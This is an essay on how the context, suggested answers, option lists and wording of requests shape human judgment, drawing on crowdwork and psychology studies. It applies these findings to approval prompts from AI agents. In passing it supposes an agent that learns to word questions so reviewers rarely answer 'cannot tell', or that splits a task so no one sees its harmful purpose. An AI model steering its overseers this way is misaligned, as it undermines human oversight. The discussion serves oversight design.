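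The two groups of workers labeled 13 of the 250 comments (5.2%) differently, which looks like a minor problem. The group that saw the context labeled nine of the 13 toxic, and the group that didn't see it labeled the other four toxic.

With context, workers labeled 16 comments as toxic. If those labels are correct, the group without context caught only 7 of the 16 (44%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 234 (1.7%). These rates are rough because the numbers are small and only three people per group judged each comment, so some labels may have changed only because different people gave them. In a larger test, workers also found fewer toxic comments without context, 59 among 10,000 compared with 151 among another 10,000 judged in context.

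A follow-up by the same research group, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), explains why such effects are easy to overlook. Comments whose label depends on the context are rare, so most comments in an ordinary sample can be judged without it. The benefit of context may show up only in a sample with enough context-dependent comments.

The same could easily happen with approval prompts, since most of the actions are harmless. A company might find that employees give the same answer to short and detailed requests 95% of the time, and wrongly conclude that the details are unnecessary.

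In both experiments, people who lacked context were more lenient overall. That fits the payment example, where the missing fact counted against approval. Missing context can also make people too strict, as it did for the four comments that looked toxic only in isolation. A command to delete a folder may look alarming to someone who doesn't know the agent created the folder an hour ago.

### Tasks that survive being cut up

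Small questions have advantages. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave 110 online workers one of three jobs: adding up a ten-item receipt, sorting seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each had, or transcribing about 30 seconds of an audiobook. Each worker did versions of the job both whole and in pieces. In pieces, the receipt came one line at a time, and the worker added each price to a running total. Sorting became a series of choices between two lines. The recording came in five parts, cut where the speaker paused.

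Workers made fewer errors in all three jobs when the work was split into pieces, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). In Cheng and colleagues' statistical model, the chance of a wrong total was about 10% for a whole receipt and 5% for one in pieces. On average, 77% of participants preferred the pieces, and they also rated them as less demanding. But splitting the receipt added about 42 seconds according to the paper's text, or 19 according to its model. Splitting the recording made no significant difference to the time, perhaps because people already paused it.

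Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pieces helped because workers could keep some of the mental work on the screen. A worker who writes down a running total, for example, doesn't have to remember it. The result is good evidence that a narrow question doesn't by itself make people judge badly, and it probably applies to some of the decisions agents bring to people. An agent that asks someone to compare two figures may get a better answer than one that hands over a whole spreadsheet.

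But each piece contained everything the worker needed. The price on one line of a receipt doesn't depend on the other lines, and the running total carried forward the only information that mattered. The recording is a slightly harder case, since a word can be unclear without its sentence, but Cheng and colleagues think that cutting at the pauses kept enough context. They also warn that many complex tasks have no obvious structure for dividing them up.

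A task can therefore be split safely only if nothing outside a piece could change the right answer to it. A worker who sees only a receipt can add up the prices, but can't reliably decide whether the company should reimburse them. The employee may have claimed the same dinner last week, and even a perfect check of the receipt might not reveal that.

Design, engineering and writing fail the test more often because their parts depend on one another. Retelny and colleagues (2017) studied crowdworkers on complex projects with fixed workflows, in which each person completes a step and passes the result on. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a page of study notes on this kind of work, workers focused on their own step and lost sight of the final product, and the workflow kept them from switching to a better plan even when they had found one. Teams whose members had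 roles and could talk to each other adapted more easily.

Workers who lose track of the overall task can also damage the plan for completing it. In Turkomatic, an experimental system, crowdworkers divided large tasks into smaller ones for other workers to do. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, some workers who no longer knew the overall task proposed subtasks that only restated earlier ones, so the work repeated instead of progressing.

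An agent can revise its plan more easily than a fixed workflow because it chooses its next step after each answer. That helps only if the person can tell the agent that its plan is wrong. An employee who has only "Approve" and "Deny" buttons can't explain, for example, that the company shouldn't be using a supplier at all.

Requesters can restore some of the context, but they aren't always good at choosing which part. *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks* (Salehi, Teevan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways for a requester to tell crowdworkers how to improve a piece of writing. Its first study tested five ways of passing on context, using 66 mediocre paragraphs, according to 1Cademy's *Study 1*. Naming the biggest problem was useful for early drafts and took the requester little effort, while highlighting the passages that needed work was more useful for later drafts.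 When the text was already good, a little communication could make matters worse.

Requesters who knew what they wanted and could comment and edit freely often corrected small details without mentioning the main problem, according to 1Cademy's *Practical implications*. An agent that writes its own requests may do the same, and telling it to "add relevant context" would leave it free to add the wrong things. Asking it for something specific, such as the biggest reason to refuse its request, might work better, although Salehi and colleagues tested writing tasks, not approvals.

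### Project Maven and consent to the whole

People who see only a fragment of a task may also be unable to decide whether they want to take part in it. Project Maven was a US Defense Department program that used AI to help analysts sort drone video and choose targets. Google worked on the program, and in October 2017 it sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a crowdwork company that later became Figure Eight, according to internal emails reported by The Intercept (2019). Crowdworkers identified the objects in the images so that Google's software could learn to tell them apart. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers stayed anonymous.

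After Google's own employees found out about the project, more than 3,000 of them signed an open letter against it, according to AI Business (2019), and several resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. The crowdworkers had labeled images for the same program, but drawing a box around a building gives a worker no reason to protest.

Google's employees and the crowdworkers differed in more than what they knew, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. The employees worked near their colleagues and had press attention, while the crowdworkers were contractors scattered across many countries. Some crowdworkers might have labeled the images even if they had known, but they never had the chance to decide.

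Krystal Kauffman's account in *Done Data Work?* (2026) is a closer comparison, because the worker, the requester and the kind of work stayed the same while the apparent purpose changed. Kauffman labeled aerial and satellite images on Mechanical Turk for a requester named GeoHIVE. For several years the tasks were to find things like whales, nesting cranes and tortoises, and Kauffman enjoyed them. Then the instructions were to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and single tire tracks in a desert. Kauffman did a few, suspected that the labels would help someone catch people, and stopped. Kauffman looked into GeoHIVE only afterward, and learned that its owner had contracts with the US military and the Department of Homeland Security.

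Kauffman still doesn't know what the labels were for, and one worker's refusal would hardly have stopped the project. But Kauffman objected as soon as she saw a hint of the purpose in the images. If GeoHIVE had asked her to mark "paths" without mentioning a border, she might never have objected.

The content of a task often gives no such hint. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Appen, a company that pays people around the world to produce training data, held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. In the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), which presents the investigation, a Somali refugee describes transcribing recordings for Appen in a Kenyan camp. One recording might be of someone talking in a market, and the next of someone worried about security in the city. He and his friends asked each other what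 the work was for but couldn't work it out. It is not known whether those recordings had anything to do with the military.

People who each see a different part of a task can piece together the whole by comparing notes, but platforms can block this. Tech Policy Press reports that data workers often have to sign agreements not to discuss a task elsewhere.

An agent could keep people from knowing what their work is for without anyone intending it. It might pay one stranger to photograph the side entrance of a building and another to note when the staff go home. Each request is harmless alone, and neither person could see that the two answers together would help a burglar. Possibly nobody would know what the pieces were for, whereas with crowdwork at least some manager at the requesting company did.

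Kauffman proposes letting workers opt out of projects that build or maintain weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already screen people on much less important criteria, such as whether they own an iPhone. The idea is sensible and easy to implement, but it depends on requesters labeling their projects honestly, and an agent would need to be able to identify the purpose of its work.

### Stating the purpose, asking back and answering "cannot tell"

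Stating the question's purpose has the best evidence of the possible remedies. In Siro and colleagues' experiment, showing workers the user's first request raised agreement on relevance from 0.53 to 0.75 and also raised agreement on usefulness. Showing the whole conversation gave workers much more to read and led to slightly lower agreement on relevance than showing the first request.

It apparently matters who words the user's goal. When GPT-4 stated it in its own words, agreement was no better than with no context at all. Current models would probably write better statements, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will still describe the goal as it misunderstood it. The user's original instruction would let a reviewer notice the misunderstanding. Copying that instruction into every request is easy, but it works less well when the goal changes along the way, which rarely happened in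 these movie conversations.

An explanation of a task's purpose can also be true but too narrow to help. A former Figure Eight worker told The Intercept that workers usually got a reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product "to help machines recognize it". The same explanation would be accurate for someone labeling drone targets. To decide whether to take part, a person needs to know who will use the result and for what.

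Sending all the context doesn't solve the problem either. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the preceding discussion, and the workers tended to ignore all of it. The researchers then showed only the discussion title and the previous comment, and asked whether that comment was more toxic, less toxic or as toxic as the one they were judging, which workers couldn't answer without reading it. An approval prompt could similarly require users to identify the account receiving the money before the Approve button appears. An agent's trace, its record of steps and reasons, can also provide context, but its length poses the same problem.

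Letting people ask questions back allows them to request exactly what they need, but it is slow with human requesters. In Salehi and colleagues' second study, seven researchers needed an average of 10.6 minutes each to give feedback on paragraphs, according to 1Cademy's *Result*. An agent can answer a question in seconds, so the main drawback is now the time it takes the reviewer. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* lists other proposals from crowdwork, including a "panic button" for workers who think a task is badly designed and a way to send work back to an earlier step. These are design suggestions with no measured effects.

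Asking back requires the employee to suspect that something is missing, and the request in the payment example gives no cause for suspicion. A standing question avoids this problem because nobody has to think of it at the time. If the agent must always report whether anything about a supplier has changed since the last payment, the new bank details will come up even though neither the agent nor the employee saw their importance. Standing questions catch only the kinds of omission that someone has foreseen. Where possible, the answer should come from the supplier's record in the accounting system, since the agent may have overlooked or misread the change.

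A "cannot tell" option helps when people can see that information is missing, as it did in VizWiz when a photograph was too blurry. Workers in Siro and colleagues' study had to label a recommended movie relevant or not relevant, even when the exchange they saw didn't settle the matter. Being forced to choose may be part of why they leaned toward "relevant", though neither experiment compared the same questions with and without the option.

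The "cannot tell" option also helps only if the agent responds to it properly. If the agent treats the answer as the absence of an objection and makes the payment, the answer has the same effect as Approve. The safe response is to hold the payment and send the missing information, or to ask someone who can find it out. This delays an agent that has a deadline, and an agent that learns from its results could come to word its questions so that people seldom choose "cannot tell."

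## How suggested answers and fixed choices pull judgment

A request can include all the context a person needs and still steer them toward one answer. For example, an agent that sorts a shop's customer complaints might receive one saying that a parcel arrived late and that the shop charged for it twice. The customer mainly wants the money back, but the agent classifies the message as a delivery complaint and asks an employee to confirm that category.

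The agent could recommend an answer ("This looks like a delivery problem. Correct?"). It could tick "Delivery" in advance, so the employee only has to press Save. It could make "Delivery" the default, which takes effect unless the employee objects within an hour. Or it could offer only "Delivery", "Damage" and "Wrong item", with no option for billing.

An employee can still give the right answer when shown a recommendation, a pre-ticked box or a default, though agreeing takes less effort. When the list leaves out billing, the employee can't choose the right answer, however carefully they read the complaint. An agent can easily leave out the right answer because it lists only the answers it has thought of. If the employee settles for "Delivery", the log will record that a person confirmed the agent's guess.

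### How far a number pulls an estimate

Psychologists have studied this kind of pull mostly with numbers. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45% among people whose wheel had stopped at 65, and 25% among those whose wheel had stopped at 10. The number on the wheel was unrelated to the correct answer, so any pull toward it was an error.

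The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose an agent asks one group of engineers whether a repair will take more or less than 20 hours, and another group whether it will take more or less than 80. The groups give median estimates of 35 and 53 hours. The index is (53 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 18 / 60 = 0.30. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is 20 / 55, or 0.36.

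An anchor's effect can depend on how extreme the anchor is. Jacowitz and Kahneman therefore had a separate group make estimates without any anchor, and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Using the same percentiles for every question makes questions about very different quantities comparable.

An agent's estimate usually contains some information, so people should often let it influence them. If the agent's errors and the person's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best combined estimate gives the agent's number a weight of

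*w* = *p*² / (*p*² + *a*²),

where *p* and *a* are the standard deviations of the person's and the agent's errors. If these are 20 and 10 hours, the best weight is 400 / 500 = 0.8. Engineers with an index of 0.30 would then be paying the agent too little attention. But if the agent has misread the job and its number is worthless, 0.30 is too much. The index measures influence, and one needs to know how good the suggestion was to say whether the influence did harm.

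Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. Northcraft and Neale found that a property's listed price affected how much people, including experts, were willing to pay for it, even when they had detailed information about its quality. An anchor also affected how people worked with an AI system in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023). In that study, 400 people searched for the best setting of two dials, first alone and then with a simple AI helper that controlled one of them. The anchor was the best possible score, which the researchers told to half the participants. That number was true and useful, so its influence wasn't necessarily a mistake.

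### Crowdworkers and the layout of a question

Agents usually ask people to make a choice rather than give a number. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) measured how the layout of a multiple-choice question changes the answer. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether a document was relevant to a search topic. With a plain layout, they agreed about 80% of the time with professional assessors who had already judged the same documents.

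In the anchoring experiment, workers first guessed whether a document was relevant after seeing only its age, its length and a random number with the impressive name "k-Index". As one would expect, they were right 49% of the time. They then saw the title and text and could change their answer. Their final answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. This is the accuracy one would expect if they kept their guess in 44% of cases and otherwise judged as well as the second group ((81 − 67) / (81 − 49) = 0.44).

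These workers had anchored on their own guesses, which they knew had almost no basis, rather than on an answer someone had suggested. When Eickhoff showed the title and text first instead, the loss disappeared.

Eickhoff tested three other effects in a similar way.

| Effect | What the layout added | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A forced guess before the text appeared | 81% correct | 67% correct |
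| Bandwagon | The true number of earlier votes for each answer | 80% correct | 76% correct |
| Decoy | A weaker document similar to a wrong option | Wrong option ranked first in 12% of cases | Wrong option ranked first in 35% |
| Ambiguity | Unimportant details marked "unknown" | 58% judged relevant | 44% judged relevant |

The decoy effect is probably the easiest for an agent to cause by accident. Eickhoff's workers ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. They ranked one irrelevant document much higher when the other irrelevant one was a poorer document of the same kind than when it was unrelated. An agent that has settled on a plan and needs to fill a list of options may well add a slightly worse variant of that plan, which would make the original look better.

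The votes behind the bandwagon result were real, but accuracy still fell because some early voters were wrong and later workers followed them. Including in an approval prompt that three colleagues approved similar payments could have the same effect, even though the statement is true and sounds helpful.

The ambiguity result seems to conflict with the experiment by Siro and colleagues, in which people without context were more lenient. The difference may come from how the missing information was presented. Siro and colleagues left out the earlier conversation, while Eickhoff showed a field marked "unknown", which workers apparently held against the document. An agent could make a harmless action look suspicious by showing fields marked "unknown", or make a doubtful one look normal by leaving those fields out.

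In a larger test with 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, workers' labels matched the experts' 79% of the time with the plain layout, 63% with the anchoring layout, and between 69% and 71% with the other three. These are large drops for changes that a designer might consider cosmetic. But Eickhoff's workers earned three cents per label and had no stake in the result, so a user who cares about the outcome may be harder to sway.

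Putting several questions on one screen can also link answers that should be separate. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had crowdworkers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers rated either one criterion per task or all five together. The average ratings barely changed, but when all five were on the screen, the variance across one worker's ratings of the same text fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles.

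Ito and Kashima attribute this to the halo effect, in which an overall impression, or one striking quality, influences the other judgments. They published the separate tasks on different days, though, and people's standards shift from day to day, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an agent that asks on one screen whether a plan is legal, safe and within budget may get three answers that all reflect one general impression. Asking separately cost Ito and Kashima twice as much, because they paid two cents for each single rating and five cents for a set of five.

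*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws and colleagues, 2021) turns findings like these into 12 questions for requesters. A short version in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) applies the checklist to a task in which workers judge whether products match a search for "paella pan". The questions there include whether workers can see other people's ratings, whether they earn a bonus for each match they find, and whether a product stands out for an irrelevant reason, such as a title in capitals. An agent could go through such a list before sending a request. The checklist only helps identify risks, so the requester still needs to find a remedy that works.

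### Reviewing labels that a model suggests

Unlike Eickhoff's experiments, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested suggestions from language models, with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people labeled each quote with any of 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text under the quote or already highlighted in the form.

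Annotators who worked without suggestions gave 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. Those who saw the suggestions gave 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display, and telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this increase. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions changed what a reader might conclude about New Yorkers from the labels. Without suggestions, annotators found four quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, but they found 19 with suggestions.

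Labels from people who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions were no longer an independent check on the model. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, against two sets of labels. It was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed its suggestions. A company that switched from the first kind of label to the second would see its model's score rise sharply even if the model hadn't changed. This doesn't prove that the annotators became less accurate, because the themes were open to interpretation, untrained annotators often disagreed about them, and GPT-4 may sometimes have noticed things that people had missed.

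Reviewing the suggestions also took longer than labeling from scratch. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 seconds with suggested labels highlighted and about 78 seconds with suggestions as text. Some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators liked the suggestions and felt more confident with them.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), every item had a correct answer. The 2,784 participants checked figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. For each item, they saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) Beck and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, so they controlled where the errors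 were. Four of the seven statements that counted toward the results were wrong.

Participants were fairly good at comparing a suggestion with a table, but poor at noticing that the AI had chosen the wrong thing to compare. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught 31%, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions.

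Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a statement as wrong. They accepted more wrong statements than the other participants did and rejected fewer correct ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but there was no difference once Beck and colleagues adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject statements without much affecting their ability to tell right from wrong. That is bad for oversight even if accuracy holds steady, because missed errors usually matter more than needless objections.

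In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than enthusiasts, although they also rejected more correct statements. Fewer than half of the participants filled in the attitude survey, and skeptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so choosing skeptical reviewers may not work as well as this result suggests. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt overall.

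### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a situation closer to an agent asking its user to check its conclusion. Participants had to decide when to believe a model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. The model was right on 75% of the questions, each of which had two possible answers. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and few participants knew much about any of these subjects.

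In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an answer and a probability, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model every time.

Participants could tell good answers from bad to some extent. When the model's answer was right, the conversation multiplied their odds on it by about 4.5 on average, enough to take someone from 50% to 82%. When it was wrong, they still moved toward it, but less, by a factor of about 2.2, enough to go from 50% to 69%. Some of those who ended up with the right answer despite the model had caught it contradicting itself, a method that may not work on a more consistent model.

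The second study gave people far better conditions. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question and asked for about 20 minutes of online research on each of 48 questions. The freelancers first gave their own probability, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then did the research. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of points to check.

People were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may feel they have confirmed the conclusion.

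That explanation is plausible, but the questions were difficult, and the study doesn't rule out that the web pages people found pointed to the wrong answer whatever they had read beforehand. For comparison, only ten people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They were right 73% of the time, so on average the model's answer seems to have made no difference. But their individual scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen it. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Perhaps the suggestions pulled everyone toward the model's own score of 75%, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

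### When a suggestion raises accuracy

A little arithmetic shows how a suggestion can help a person while the person adds nothing to the agent. For questions with two answers, let *m* be the share of suggestions that are right, *H* the reviewer's catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The final share of right answers is

*m*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *m*)*H*.

Suppose a person is right 55% of the time alone and a model is right 75% of the time. If the person rejects 5% of the model's good suggestions and 10% of its bad ones, their accuracy with the model is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 74%. That is 19 percentage points better than working alone, but the person still accepts nine out of ten of the model's errors. If the model is right only 40% of the time on an unfamiliar kind of task and the person trusts it as much as before, accuracy is 44%, which is worse than working alone.

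The reviewer improves on the model's own accuracy only if

(1 − *m*)*H* > *mF*.

For a reviewer to raise the share of right answers, their catch rate must be more than three times their false-alarm rate if the model is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times if it is right 95% of the time. A better model's answers are therefore harder to improve on. Review can still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a needless objection, as when an agent is about to delete a database.

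Reviewers can improve on a model's answers most easily when they know something the model doesn't. In a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarize, people working with AI tended to outperform either alone if the people were initially better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding people usually lowered its performance. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people who could question a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model's.

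So the complaint-sorting agent's suggestion is fairly safe when the employee knows the customer or the shop's rules, and when a wrong category would be obvious from the complaint. The suggestion is more likely to spread the agent's errors when the employee has to rely on the agent's reading of the complaint, or doesn't know how the shop distinguishes delivery complaints from billing complaints.

### Remedies and their costs

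The most obvious remedy is to have people answer before they see the suggestion. Everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies did so and still moved toward the model's wrong answers, so answering first isn't enough. It may have helped, but the studies had no group that saw the model's answer first for comparison. Eickhoff's result suggests that people should also see the evidence before they answer, because an early guess can itself become an anchor. The employee should read the complaint, choose a category and only then see the agent's choice. This adds a step to every item, including the many on which the two would have agreed, but it records whether the agent changed the employee's mind.

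Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a screen so that people must think before they can rely on a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forms in an experiment with 199 people. Participants either answered first, waited for the suggestion to appear, or had to click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its approval screens by user satisfaction would probably drop the most effective ones.

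Arguments for both answers can also help. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the participants read the model's argument for each answer before questioning the model. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and their probability estimates matched the outcomes less well, apparently because they also trusted the model less when it was right. The arguments take time to read, and an agent can only argue for options it has identified.

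Shuffling the options addresses only the effect of their order. If people favor whatever comes first, a random order spreads that advantage across the answers over many requests. It does little for a question that goes to one person once, since some option still has to come first. It also doesn't remove the decoy effect, which appeared in Eickhoff's study even though the documents were shuffled. On prompts that people answer many times a day, moving the buttons around could also lead them to press the wrong one.

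A "none of these" option is the only one of these remedies that helps when the list lacks the right answer, and it is easy to add. But Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that requiring a correction could discourage people from using it. If "none of these" opens a box where employees must type the correct category, some will probably choose "Delivery" to avoid typing. A safer design would let employees reject the list with one click and ask for details afterward, or let someone else supply them. The agent would then sometimes be told only that it was wrong, and would have to stop until it found out why.

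Warning people by showing them wrong suggestions first seems less promising. Beck and colleagues started half of their participants with three wrong suggestions and the other half with three correct ones, and this made no measurable difference to the next seven answers. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also made no measurable difference.

Companies can also leave the suggestion out of a random sample of requests. This shows how often people would reach the agent's answer on their own, though it doesn't help with the requests that still include a suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues could measure this only because some annotators had worked without suggestions. Those annotators were also the fastest, so the sample doesn't have to slow anyone down. But they were less sure of their answers, so employees may well ask for the suggestions back.

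## How the wording of a request changes the answer

An agent that recommends nothing and preselects no answer still has to choose how to word its question. Suppose an agent cleaning up a company's storage needs a decision about some old backups. It could ask "Should I delete the old backups?" or "Should I keep the old backups?", with the same facts and the same Yes and No buttons. Someone with a settled view should answer Yes to one question and No to the other, but surveys suggest that many people won't. A change in the answer caused by the wording alone is called a framing effect.

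### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

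Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional life or dollar counts for less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of an outcome is the square root of the number of people. Saving 200 for certain is then worth √200, or 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3, or 8.2. Counted as deaths, losing 400 for certain weighs √400, or 20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 weighs only 16.3. The certain option looks better as a gain and worse as a loss. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

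Tversky and Kahneman found the effect among university faculty and physicians as well as students, and other researchers have reproduced it on Mechanical Turk, according to Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*. The two versions arguably don't give quite the same information, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400 and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. A request from an agent can be just as incomplete. An agent that has damaged 600 customer records could offer to "recover 200" or to "accept the loss of 400", and each phrase leaves out what happens to the other records.

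Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments more closely resembles a question asked in the middle of a task. Students considered a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. If it continued, they would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Other students chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The odds were the same, but only 42% chose the $30. One student in ten played for real money. The word "certain" apparently made the $30 more attractive, even though students had only a 25% chance of getting it. An agent could cause the same mistake by writing "Once the server is back, this method is guaranteed to keep your data" when the server probably won't come back.

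Splitting one decision into two questions can also change the choice. In another experiment, 150 students saw two choices between gambles, then made both. Most (73%) took a certain gain of $240 in one and a 75% risk of losing $1,000 in the other. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to 86 other students, all chose the better one.

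Gain and loss wording can also affect how hard people work alongside an AI system. In the dial-setting experiment by Gurney and colleagues, half of the participants tried to collect points and the other half tried to lose as few as possible, though the task was the same. When the AI helper took over one dial, the people avoiding losses tried about 20 fewer settings than they had alone, and their scores fell. The people collecting points tried about six fewer, and their scores held steady. The people avoiding losses had also searched more when working alone, so they could cut back more. Gurney and colleagues suggest that the people avoiding losses trusted the helper too much.

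### Forbidding, allowing and saying yes

In 1941, Rugg reported that when interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said no. When the question was whether it should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes, although not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

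People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57% of a comparable group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If everyone had answered according to their view of crime, the two shares would have added up to about 100%, not 117%. The simplest explanation is that about 17% of people agreed with either statement.

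The same arithmetic shows how this could affect an approval prompt. Suppose a reviewer who stops 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of acceptable ones now answers 17% of requests with an automatic yes.

| Wording | Dangerous actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic answers | 80% | 5% |
| "Should I go ahead?" | 66% | 4% |
| "Should I stop?" | 83% | 21% |

The second wording catches more dangerous actions, but only because the reviewer also stops actions at random.

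These figures are invented, and real approval prompts may behave differently. Rugg's result points the other way. If the habit of agreeing had been stronger, more people would have said yes to "forbid" than no to "allow". With a question like "Should I block this command?", the habit of agreeing would increase the number of blocks, while the reluctance to forbid would reduce it. Only a test on real prompts can show which effect is larger.

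People may be especially prone to acquiescence when "yes" means "go ahead" in every prompt in a series. *The Pragmatic American*, an article on surveys about crime, notes that the problem also arises outside agree-or-disagree questions when a set of statements all point in the same direction. Opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, according to research cited in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), so "Is this plan acceptable?" is probably riskier than "Did you order 40 chairs?" *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) attributes differences in one wording effect to cultural values, so a prompt that works well in one country may need retesting in another.

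### Instructions for paid labeling

Crowdworkers can answer quite differently even when the words of a question barely change. Kern and colleagues had 917 online workers judge whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Every version of the task used the same definitions, examples and 3,000 tweets, and the versions differed only in how the two questions were arranged.

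| Arrangement | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

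Workers found the least of both when the two questions shared a screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common arrangement because it takes the fewest clicks. Workers also tended to find less of whichever they were asked about second. Fatigue may partly explain this when they went through all their tweets twice, but it is a less plausible explanation when the second question came one screen later.

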